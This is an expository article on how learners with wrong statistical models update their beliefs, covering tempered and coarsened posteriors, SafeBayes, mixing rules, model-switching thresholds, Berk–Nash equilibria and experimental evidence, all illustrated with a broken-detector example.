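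Bissiri and colleagues also suggest asking people how much some imagined data should change their beliefs. Suppose someone feels that the odds for state A should be 20 to 1 after 60 *a* signals in 100 readings, rather than the 3,300 to 1 that Bayes's rule gives. That implies a rate of 0.37. But at that rate, 1,000 typical readings from the broken detector would give odds for A of 3.2 million to 1, which the person might find as absurd as the original figure.

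Updating at any fixed lower rate delays the learner's certainty in the wrong state but doesn't prevent it. At a rate of 0.1, the learner reaches odds of 58 to 1 after 1,000 readings instead of 100, and 4 × 10^17 to 1 after 10,000 instead of 1,000.

### Let the power shrink as data accumulate

The power has to fall as the number of signals rises, or the odds will grow forever. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive such a power by assuming that the observed signals are a slightly corrupted copy of ideal signals that obey the model exactly. The learner should then condition on the ideal data being within some KL divergence R of the observed data, rather than on having seen exactly these data.

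The learner doesn't know R, so Miller and Dunson give it an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α. The resulting belief, the *coarsened posterior*, is approximately an ordinary posterior with the likelihood raised to the power

1 / (1 + n/α)

Under this power, n signals count as only n/(1 + n/α) signals, which is close to n when n is much smaller than α and never exceeds α. The power changes with each new signal, and the learner must apply the new power to all the old signals too, so it can't just update its previous belief.

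The table shows typical runs from the broken detector with α = 100.

| Readings | Readings they count as | Odds for A, Bayes's rule | Odds for A, rate of 0.1 | Odds for A, coarsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 58 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10^176 to 1 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| no limit | 100 | no limit | no limit | 58 to 1 |

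The cap is the ratio of two probabilities. State A has a KL divergence of 0.0051 from the detector's behaviour, and state B has one of 0.0457. Under the learner's distribution for R, the probability that corruption is large enough to explain the divergence is about 60% for state A and about 1% for state B, a ratio of 58 to 1.

That still leaves the learner 98% sure of the wrong state, because coarsening allows for small departures from the model's predictions, and the readings would be a large departure if the state were B. Coarsening offers more protection when the evidence is nearly balanced. If the detector showed *a* on 51% of readings, the belief in A would level off at 69%, whereas under Bayes's rule it would approach certainty. If a fair coin were tossed 10,000 times and the candidate probabilities of heads were 40% and 60%, a lead of 100 heads would give odds of 1.5 to 1 instead of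 4 × 10^17 to 1. In the coin example, the coarsened posterior even satisfies Autzen's stronger principle, since the belief approaches one half as the tosses accumulate.

For frequencies near one half, Miller and Dunson suggest setting α to 1/(2ε²), where ε is the shift in frequency that corruption might plausibly cause. An α of 100 corresponds to a shift of about seven percentage points. In their example, scientists want to know whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time, and they expect errors to shift the rate by about two points, so α is 1,250. If the recorded rate is 51%, Bayes's rule eventually rejects one half. After 100,000 trials it gives that hypothesis a probability of about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior still gives it 96%. If the recorded rate is 56%, both methods reject one half.

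Coarsening can also keep a flexible model from finding groups that don't exist. Miller and Dunson simulate data from two lopsided groups and fit a model that represents the data as a mixture of bell curves. With the ordinary posterior, the number of curves keeps growing with the sample size, because no single curve fits a lopsided group. The number settles at two with the coarsened posterior.

### A regression with too many easy points

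A learning rate can also correct an error that Bayes's rule makes worse as data accumulate. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen designed the experiments to produce such an error with ordinary tools.

In one of them, a computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. If it lands heads, the computer picks x at random between −1 and 1 and draws y from a bell curve centered on zero. If it lands tails, the computer sets both x and y to exactly zero. The correct curve is the flat line y = 0. The learner considers that line along with polynomials of degree up to 50. Its only false assumption is that the noise is equally large at every x.

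After 100 points, Bayes's rule produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly, even though half the points lay exactly on the correct curve, which should have made the problem easier. When the learner was given only the noisy points, for which its model is right, it did well.

An average of bad curves can make good probability forecasts. When curves agree at zero and fan out elsewhere, averaging their forecasts gives a narrow forecast where there is no noise and a wide one where there is some. No single curve in the model can do this. The average therefore gets a better log score than the flat line, even though its centre, which determines its squared error, is worse. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that someone who cares only about log loss should keep using Bayes's rule.

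Their method, *SafeBayes*, tries several learning rates. For each rate, it goes through the data in order, predicts each point from the earlier ones, and adds up the losses. It then uses the rate with the smallest total. The main version scores the individual curves that are plausible under the posterior rather than the average of their forecasts, so a set of bad curves can't score well just because their average predicts well. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and recovered something close to the flat line.

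Across the experiments with wrong models, SafeBayes clearly beat Bayes's rule and did better than cross-validation, a standard way to tune a model on held-out data. When the model was right, SafeBayes did hardly worse than Bayes's rule and sometimes did better. One of its four versions performed poorly, however. A learner that treated the learning rate as one more unknown and estimated it by Bayes's rule did not slow down enough. Grünwald and van Ommen say they don't know how often real data behave like the data in these experiments.

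SafeBayes would not help the learner with the broken detector. State A predicts the readings better than state B does, so settling on A sooner makes the learner's total loss smaller, and SafeBayes would therefore leave the learning rate at one.

### Mix the old belief with the new one

The psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards described another kind of caution in 1966. A person works out what Bayes's rule recommends, then moves only part of the way there:

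new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

Sebastian Bervoets, Mathieu Faure and Ludovic Renou study this rule in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*. They let the weight γ shrink towards zero as signals accumulate, but slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity, as with 1/n or 1/√n. They cite evidence that people react less to each new observation the more they have already seen.

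Their theorem covers a finite list of candidates, each of which gives every possible signal a positive probability. With the mixing rule, forecasts approach those of the best mixture of candidates, measured by KL divergence, whereas a Bayesian's forecasts approach those of the best single candidate. If some mixture matches the true process, the mixing rule's forecasts approach the true probabilities.

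The broken detector shows *a* 55% of the time, and a mixture of three parts state A to one part state B gives

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

So the learner's belief in A converges to 75%. Suppose the belief is at 90%, so the learner forecasts *a* with probability 58%. Bayes's rule would take the belief to 93.1% after an *a* and to 85.7% after a *b*. Since *a* appears on 55% of readings, the average of these is 89.8%, slightly below where it started. From 60%, the average is 60.6%, slightly above, and the upward and downward moves balance only at 75%.

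When each update is small, random variation in the observations averages out before the belief has moved far, so the belief follows its average change. Bayes's rule applies the full update each time, and successive updates multiply the odds. The outcome then depends on the average change in the log odds, which favours A whatever the current belief.

The approach can be very slow. With weights of 1/√n, the learner's belief is typically about 72% after 1,000 readings and within a few points of 75% after 10,000. With weights of 1/n, it would be only around 60% after a million.

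Bervoets and colleagues contrast their rule with one that raises each new likelihood to a smaller power than the last, and argue that this second rule converges to the same beliefs as Bayes's rule. That is true if the powers add up to infinity, though with powers of 1/n the learner would need about 10^49 readings to become 99% sure of A. If the powers have a finite sum, as with 1/n², the log odds level off at a finite value and the learner never becomes certain.

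The mixing rule gives the correct forecast of 55%, but the learner leans towards A when the state is B. Its 75% weight on A is the weight that produces the correct forecast, and it doesn't reflect how likely the detector is to be broken.

Bervoets and colleagues make the same point with their learner that misreads its main signal. The signal appears two thirds of the time in the true state, but the learner expects it 10% of the time in that state and 90% of the time in the other. Mixing leaves a probability of 7/24, or 29%, on the true state, where Bayes's rule leaves none. If the learner instead expects the signal 90% of the time in the true state and 10% in the other, Bayes's rule puts all the probability on the true state, and mixing puts only 17/24, or 71%, there. When the two rules end in different places, mixing brings the learner closer to the true state only if Bayes's rule would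 have led it to the wrong one.

Mixing also can't help when the truth lies outside the range of the candidates. If the detector showed *a* on 65% of readings, the best mixture would be state A alone, and the learner would become certain of it.

### Score the average forecast

A learner can aim for the best mixture directly. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the same trade-off as Bissiri and colleagues but change what counts as fitting the data. With log loss, Bayes's rule scores each parameter value separately and then averages the scores. The *predictively oriented posterior* averages the forecasts first and scores the result:

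Bayes: minimise −sum of [average of log P(signal | parameter)] + KL(belief‖prior)

Predictively oriented: minimise −sum of log [average of P(signal | parameter)] + KL(belief‖prior)

Dividing belief between two states can't improve the fit under the first formula, because an average of two scores is never better than the better score. It can under the second formula, because a forecast of 55% fits the broken detector better than 40% or 60% does. The learner's belief in A is then about 70% after 100 typical readings and 74% after 1,000. It approaches 75% much sooner than under the mixing rule.

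McLatchie and colleagues prove that if a mixture of parameter values predicts better than any single value, the predictively oriented posterior eventually forecasts better than the Bayesian one. If the model is right, the two forecast almost equally well in large samples. In one test, the researchers used both to predict the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, which indicate how far away these objects are. The Bayesian intervals were overconfident, especially at levels above 90%, while the predictively oriented intervals contained the true values about as often as they should.

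Interpreting the parameters is harder. McLatchie and colleagues also fit a standard curve to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, relating the chance of success to distance. The Bayesian posterior for the effect of distance has a single narrow peak, while their posterior has two, which they suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. But the data contain only distances and results, not who made each putt, so a mixture of two curves makes exactly the same predictions as one curve of a different shape. The two peaks may only mean that the standard curve has the wrong shape.

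With this method, the learner can't update step by step, computing its next belief from the current one and a new signal. The method also takes a lot of computing, and simple implementations fail when there are many parameters. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, reduce this burden with an approximation that standard sampling software can use.

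If the two kinds of posterior agree only when the model is adequate, disagreement between them is a sign that it is inadequate. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* tests for this by measuring the gap between their forecasts, then simulating many data sets from the fitted model to estimate how large a gap to expect if the model is right. In simulations, the test detected wrong regression curves. Detection was easier with more data and harder with more parameters.

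The test takes too long for some applications, such as reconstructing the speed of seismic waves underground from their travel times. For that application, the researchers instead compared the two posteriors by eye, using simulated data from 16 sensors. The posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the right sensor positions, but the Bayesian posterior was clearly more confident near the sensors when the positions were wrong. The comparison took only about twice as much computing as the Bayesian analysis alone.

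After 1,000 typical readings from the broken detector, the two forecasts would be 60% and 55%. For a working detector in state A, they would differ by only half a percentage point. But the comparison can't detect a fault that no mixture can correct. If the detector showed *a* on 90 of 100 readings, both forecasts would be 60%, but a simple count of the readings would reveal the fault.

### The price when the model is right

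All these rules protect the learner by ignoring some of the evidence, which is a waste if the detector works. The next table compares them on typical runs. Its last column shows how many readings a learner needs to become 99% sure of A when the detector works and the state is A.

| Rule | Broken detector: belief in A after 1,000 readings | Broken detector: eventual belief in A | Working detector: readings until 99% sure of A |
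|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | over 99.9% | 100% | 57 |
| Learning rate of 0.1 | 98% | 100% | 570 |
| Coarsened posterior, α = 100 | 98% | 98% | 130 |
| Mixing, weights of 1/√n | 72% | 75% | about 100,000 |
| Predictively oriented posterior | 74% | 75% | 2,800 |

The rules that are least affected by a broken detector also respond most slowly to a working one. This hardly affects forecasts. After 1,000 readings from a working detector, the mixing rule forecasts *a* at about 58% instead of 60%. But the delay could be worse than the risk of a fault for someone who must act on the state.

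Miller and Dunson point out that their method leaves the posterior too wide if the data are cleaner than expected. With α = 100, a working detector in state A can never multiply the odds of A by more than about 3,300. A learner that starts at a million to one against A would therefore never favour A, however long the detector ran, whereas under Bayes's rule a lead of 35 would be enough.

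## Replace the model: when learners switch and when a wrong model survives

A wider model and a slower learning rate both change how the learner treats every signal, including signals from a working detector. A learner could instead apply Bayes's rule within one model, without slowing its updates, until the evidence against that model is strong enough, then switch to another. Whether the learner abandons a wrong model this way depends on what triggers the switch and on whether its own actions affect the data it sees.

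### Switch when something too improbable happens

Bayes's rule gives no answer when a learner sees something it had considered impossible, because the formula would divide by zero. In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, Ortoleva (2012) proposes a rule that covers both this case and events the learner considered possible but very unlikely. Ortoleva's 2010 working paper describes an investor whose economic model assigned a tiny probability to a financial crisis. When the crisis comes, the investor may decide that the model was wrong and look for a new one.

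The learner has several candidate priors, each of which describes both the states and how the signals arise, so we can think of them as models. It also has a probability for each candidate and a threshold ε. The rule has four steps:

1. Use the most probable candidate and ignore the others.
2. When information arrives, find the probability that this candidate gave it.
3. If that probability is above ε, keep the candidate and update it by Bayes's rule.
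4. Otherwise, use the information to update the probabilities of all the candidates, and adopt the one that is now most probable.

If ε is zero, the learner is an ordinary Bayesian until something impossible happens.

Suppose the learner with the broken detector has two candidates. "Working" has a probability of 99% and treats states A and B as equally likely. "Broken" has a probability of 1% and, as before, allows any frequency of *a*. The information is the number of *a* signals so far, and ε is one in a thousand. In a typical run, the count becomes improbable enough to trigger the fourth step after about 550 readings, but "working" is still more probable than "broken", so the learner adopts it again. "Broken" becomes the more probable candidate only after about 1,420 readings. The learner's belief in A then falls from near certainty to 50% in one step, whereas it fell gradually when both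 hypotheses were in a single model.

The threshold is hard to choose because any exact sequence of readings becomes improbable as it grows longer, even when the model is right. With a threshold of 5%, the learner would reconsider its model after five readings, whatever they were, or by 100 readings if it looked only at the count.

A Bayesian would average the forecasts of all the candidate models instead of using one at a time. Ortoleva thinks people have reasons not to do this, because working out many models takes effort and complicated theories can fit chance patterns in the data. Ortoleva also derives the rule from an axiom that restricts circular reactions to news. Suppose learning of event 1 would make someone sure of event 2, learning of event 2 would make them sure of event 3, and learning of event 3 would make them sure of event 1. The axiom requires this person to hold the same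 beliefs whichever of the three events they learn of.

### Switch when a rival does much better

An improbable result is weak evidence against a model if every alternative makes it just as improbable. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, therefore studies a learner that compares its model with a rival. The learner has a prior over the parameters of each model and a threshold α, which is greater than one. In every period, it does the following:

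1. Calculate the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival, divided by their probability under the current model.
2. Switch to the rival if the Bayes factor exceeds α. The old model then becomes the rival, so the learner can switch back later.
3. Update its beliefs about the parameters of both models by Bayes's rule.
4. Take the action that looks best under the model it now uses.

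As in Box's check, the probability of the data under a model is an average over its parameters, weighted by the prior.

The threshold is above one because changing models takes effort and the evidence is noisy. Ba gives the example of a university that promotes people according to journal rankings and would replace that system only if another were clearly better. The statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery recommended a threshold of 20 for "strong evidence".

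With that threshold, the dogmatic learner would switch to the engineer's correct description of the broken detector after about 450 typical readings. If the rival model described a broken detector with an unknown frequency, the switch would take about 1,080 readings. Raising the threshold to a million would delay the switch to the engineer's description only until about 2,550 readings.

A high threshold makes a learner less likely to abandon a correct model by chance. Suppose one of the model's parameter values is true and had a prior probability of w. The probability of the data under the model is then at least w times their true probability. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a given rival ever triggers a switch at threshold α is at most 1/(wα). For a working detector in state A, w is one half, so a threshold of 20 limits this chance to 10%, while a threshold of 3 would limit it only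 to 67%.

This protection depends on averaging over the parameters. In the *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025), Ba considers a learner that instead judges each model by its best-fitting parameter. A rival that contains the current model plus extra parameters can then never fit worse, so a learner that switches to it never switches back. Suppose the current model is that a coin is fair, which is true, and the rival allows any frequency of heads. With a threshold of 20, the learner switches as soon as the share of heads is about 2.4 standard deviations from one half. If the tosses continue for long enough, the learner is certain to switch at this threshold or any higher one.

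Considering many rivals at once has a similar effect. If 32 rivals each give a probability of almost 1 to a different sequence for the first five tosses, one of them will have a Bayes factor of nearly 32 against the fair coin after those tosses, however they land. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, an earlier version of Ba's work, shows that the learner may abandon even the true model if the number of rivals is unlimited. The learner can prevent this by limiting the number of rivals and raising the threshold to suit that number.

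Switching also breaks Bayes's rule, which exposes the learner to sure losses. Suppose a learner thinks that an event E has a probability of 1%, and that A would be 99% probable if E happened. But if E does happen, the learner will switch models and consider A only 50% probable. A bookmaker can sell the learner a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if A is true, and refund the price if E does not happen. If E happens, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 cents and makes 49 cents. By adding a side bet on E, the bookmaker can make about half a cent whatever happens. The loss is small because the learner expects to switch rarely. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves more generally that someone who is almost always Bayesian is open only to small sure losses.

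### When the learner only watches

In the simplest case of Ba's theory, the learner's actions do not affect the signals. The learner's model can then survive against slightly different rivals only if one of its parameter values predicts the true frequencies. It can survive against every rival only if that value also has a prior probability of at least 1/α.

In Ba's example, a task succeeds half the time. The learner's model predicts a 50% success rate if the learner's luck is good and 30% if it is bad. The rival model predicts 50%. The learner becomes certain that its luck is good, and the Bayes factor in favour of the rival settles at one divided by the prior probability of good luck. If the learner switches models at a threshold of 20, it keeps its model when that prior was 10%, because the Bayes factor settles at 10. With a prior of 4%, the Bayes factor settles at 25, and the learner drops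 its model even though that model had already led it to the right answer.

The dogmatic learner that expects 60% or 40% eventually abandons its model once it considers the true description. But a rival model can fit the readings better and still be wrong about the state. Suppose the learner first considers the weak detector, which shows *a* on 55% of readings in state A and 45% in state B. After about 580 typical readings, the learner switches to this model and remains certain of A. If the engineer then supplies the correct description, the Bayes factor in favour of that description never exceeds 2, because both models can predict 55%. If the engineer had come first, the learner would have kept the correct description even after considering the weak detector. The learner's final belief about the state therefore depends on which rival it considered first.

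Whether the learner switches models also depends on which rivals it considers. If it considers only rivals in which the detector is more reliable than it thought, none fits better than 60%, so it can keep its model however bad the misfit becomes.

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein suggest another reason why a learner might keep a wrong model, even when its actions do not affect the data. According to the summary in *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023), people pay attention only to events they think matter for their payoffs. They may switch to a correct model if theirs is wrong about how often one of these events happens.

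A dogmatic learner with limited attention would have no reason to remember the total number of readings, because its odds depend only on the lead of *a* over *b*. Without that total, it couldn't detect the misfit, however much data it collected.

### When actions shape the data

A learner's actions can determine what data it sees. A firm, for example, observes demand only at the prices it charges. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the long-run beliefs of such a learner depend on how often it has taken each action. As in Berk's theorem, belief concentrates on the parameters with the smallest KL divergence, but here the divergence is averaged over the learner's actions. When the belief changes, the learner may act differently, which changes the data and can change the best-fitting parameter.

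This process can come to rest at a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. It consists of a belief and a set of frequencies σ(x), one for each action x, that satisfy two conditions:

- Every action the learner takes is one of the best available, given its belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to parameters θ that minimise

sum over actions x of σ(x) × KL(true process given x ‖ θ given x)

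If the minimum is zero, the learner's predictions are exactly right for every action it takes, and economists call the equilibrium *self-confirming*. The learner may still be wrong about what would happen if it did something else.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack showed in 2018 how overconfidence can lead to such an equilibrium. Ba works through a small version in which an artist chooses an effort level of 0, 1 or 2. Average sales are

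(effort + talent) × demand

and effort costs effort × (effort + 0.5). The artist's talent is really 1, and demand is really 2. The artist is certain about their own talent and tries to learn about demand from sales. The table gives the true results of each effort level, and the level of demand that would explain the sales if the artist's talent were 2 or 0.

| Effort | Average sales | Cost | Profit | Demand inferred with talent 2 | Demand inferred with talent 0 |
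|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | none fits |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

Effort 1 is the best choice. An artist who doesn't know demand will choose effort 0 if they think it is below 1.5, effort 2 if they think it is above 3.5, and effort 1 in between.

Suppose an overconfident artist is certain of a talent of 2 and starts with the correct belief about demand. They choose effort 1 and expect sales of 6, but sales average only 4. Since they never doubt their talent, they conclude that demand is about 1.33 and stop making an effort. They now expect sales of about 2.67 and get 2. As these results accumulate, their estimate of demand falls to 1.

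At that point, the artist's model fits the sales data. A talent of 2 and a demand of 1 predict sales of 2 at zero effort, and so do a talent of 1 and a demand of 2. This is a self-confirming equilibrium. The artist earns 2 instead of 2.5 and can't tell why from the sales figures, because the artist responded to disappointing sales by working less and so stopped producing the evidence that could have exposed the mistake.

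An underconfident artist, who is certain their talent is 0, doesn't get stuck like this. At effort 1, the artist sees sales of 4 and infers that demand is 4, so they raise their effort to 2. They then see sales of 6 and infer that demand is only 3, which makes effort 1 the best choice again. No single level of demand explains both results.

There is still a Berk–Nash equilibrium. If sales are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 1, and the artist considers every level of demand possible, then in equilibrium the artist chooses effort 2 a fifth of the time and effort 1 otherwise, and believes that demand is 3.5. The artist's predictions are half a unit too low at effort 1 and one unit too high at effort 2. The average divergence is 0.2 per period, so the Bayes factor in favour of the correct model would typically pass 20 after about 15 periods. The underconfident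 artist earns 2.2 on average, more than the overconfident artist, but is much more likely to discover the mistake.

### Which wrong models survive

Ba says that a model *persists* against a rival if there is a positive probability that the learner eventually settles on it permanently. Some wrong models can persist against every possible rival, including the truth. A model can do this for at least some priors if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner using only this model could reach and never leave. Without such an equilibrium, it can't do so for any prior, however high the threshold.

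Even a small change is enough to beat a model that lacks such an equilibrium. A rival that shifts each of the model's predictions slightly towards the truth predicts better whenever those predictions are wrong, so the Bayes factor in its favour grows past any threshold.

Even when a suitable equilibrium exists, the learner might switch models before reaching it. Under some technical conditions, Ba proves that a model persists against every rival exactly when the parameters that support such equilibria have a total prior probability of at least 1/α, where α is the switching threshold. If the overconfident artist's threshold is 20, the artist must initially assign a probability of at least 5% to demand being 1. With a higher threshold, the model can persist even if the artist starts out less pessimistic about demand.

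Without the technical conditions, the evidence that leads a learner towards the equilibrium may also make it switch. In one of Ba's examples, each of two tasks succeeds half the time. The learner thinks that the first succeeds 50% of the time with good luck and 30% with bad, while the second succeeds 40% of the time either way. It starts out thinking good and bad luck equally likely, and tries the first task. The rival model correctly predicts 50% for both tasks, and the threshold for switching is 1.1.

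If the learner fails, it becomes more pessimistic about its luck and moves to the second task, where it learns nothing more about luck and eventually sees that 40% is too low. If it succeeds, the Bayes factor rises to 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and it switches to the rival model at once. The learner ends up with the rival either way, even though its original model would have predicted perfectly if the learner had stayed with the first task and become sure of its good luck.

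Ba uses these results to explain why overconfidence is more common than underconfidence. The example above fits this explanation, but mild underconfidence can survive too. An artist who is certain of a talent of 0.5 infers from sales of 4 at effort 1 that demand is about 2.67, and keeps choosing effort 1. This is also a self-confirming equilibrium, but it is harmless because the artist makes the best choice. In the earlier version, Ba finds a similar asymmetry among investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market, so they never find out that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn.

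A wrong model can even replace a correct one. In another of Ba's examples, people choose between left-leaning, moderate and right-leaning news outlets, and the truth lies in the middle. The correct model allows for all three positions, while a simpler model allows only for left and right and underestimates how much the outlets slant their reports. For someone who reads only the left-leaning outlet, these mistakes cancel out, so the simpler model predicts the mix of stories exactly. Ba proves in an appendix that a reader who starts with the correct model, but is almost certain that one side is right, will almost certainly end up with the simpler one. Lowering the threshold for switching is therefore not a safe remedy, because it makes good models as well as bad ones easier to abandon.

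### Selection by payoff

In Fudenberg and Lanzani's theory, each generation uses its models to learn from the actions and results of the previous one. Models become more common when they lead to more profitable actions, rather than when they fit the data better. Occasionally, a few people adopt a wider model, which spreads if they do well enough.

The two tests can favour different models. The earlier coin lands heads 67% of the time. Suppose a group of people are certain that the figure is 90% and profit from even-money bets on heads. A few of them then start to consider 40% as well. They find that 40% fits better, so they bet on tails and lose money, and their wider model does not spread. But Ba's learner, with a threshold of 20, would replace the 90% model with a 40% model after about 60 typical tosses. The tosses don't depend on anyone's bets, so the two tests can give different results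 even when nobody's actions affect the data.

The tests give the same result for self-confirming equilibria. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that no wider model can displace these equilibria, because the existing model already predicts the data perfectly. The overconfident artists' model would therefore survive, but the underconfident artists' model would not, because an artist who also considered a talent of 1 would learn the truth from their varied results and earn 2.5 instead of 2.2.

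A new model can also replace an old one without being more profitable itself. The people who adopt it may try an action that nobody else was taking, and even if they lose by it, their results may show users of the old model that another action would be better. Fudenberg and Lanzani find that differences in what people want help in a similar way. People who share a wrong model but want different things take different actions and produce more informative data, so they are less likely to keep the mistake than a closed group of similar people.

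### What people do in experiments

These theories assume that people reason correctly within a model. *Learning with Misspecified Models* (Galindo, 2023) tests this assumption in a laboratory experiment. Subjects choose repeatedly, and their results depend on their choice, their ability and an unknown outside condition. Galindo records their choices and their beliefs about their ability. In a second treatment, subjects learn about another participant's ability, knowing only that person's gender and nationality.

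The experiment compares four kinds of learner:

- The dogmatic learner never revises its initial belief about ability.
- The switcher changes to another belief about ability if the likelihood ratio passes a threshold, as in Ba's rule.
- The full Bayesian revises all its beliefs correctly, but can still get stuck if its actions produce data that confirm a mistake.
- The learner with *misattribution bias* gives ability too much credit for good results and blames bad results on outside conditions.

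Misattribution best explained the behaviour of most subjects. A smaller group behaved more like dogmatic learners or switchers, and very few behaved like full Bayesians. The bias was no more common when subjects judged themselves than when they judged someone else. Galindo suggests that the reasons differ, because people like to think well of themselves, while those who underestimated another participant seemed to overcorrect after seeing that person's good results.

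This is evidence that certainty in a wrong model is not the main cause of overconfidence, because misattribution can make people overconfident even if they start with the right belief. It matters less for the long-run theories, which describe what happens after far more feedback than a laboratory session can provide.

People may also stay too close to the old model when they look for a new one. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite a 2022 experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which people responded to evidence they couldn't explain by making small adjustments to their model, which usually did not lead them to the correct one.

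In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) study how people use rival models they already know about. Subjects see a signal that either of two models could have produced, and estimate the probability of a state. The researchers show them what a Bayesian would conclude under each model, so the subjects need only decide how much weight to give each conclusion. Each subject does this seven times with various pairs of models. Since the subjects' actions don't affect the signals, the results are directly relevant to a learner that only observes.

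| How subjects combined the models | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Used only the model that fitted the signal better | about 33% |
| Used only the model that fitted the signal worse | 12% |
| Weighted the models by their initial probabilities | 18% |
| Weighted the models correctly, by Bayes's rule | 8% |

Aina and Schneider attribute most of the answers in the second row to subjects misidentifying which model fit better. Subjects were fairly consistent, with more than 40% using the same method in all seven tasks.

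Choosing the better-fitting model after each signal can make someone more confident of a state whatever the signal is. Suppose states A and B are equally likely, as are two models, and the signal is either *a* or *b*. In the first model, *a* has a probability of 80% in state A and 40% in state B. In the second, *b* has those probabilities. The first model fits better if *a* appears, and the second fits better if *b* appears. In either case, the better-fitting model puts the probability of A at 67%. Someone who always adopts that model will therefore favour A, and could have known this in advance. A Bayesian would stay at 50% after either signal, because the two models' conclusions balance when each is weighted by its probability given the signal.

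Half of the pairs of answers that Aina and Schneider could check had this fault, with both signals moving the subject's belief in the same direction. The subjects had no stake in which state was true, so wishful thinking can't easily explain the fault. In a further study, the researchers added a third model that predicted the correct Bayesian answer, but choosing the best-fitting model was still the most common method.
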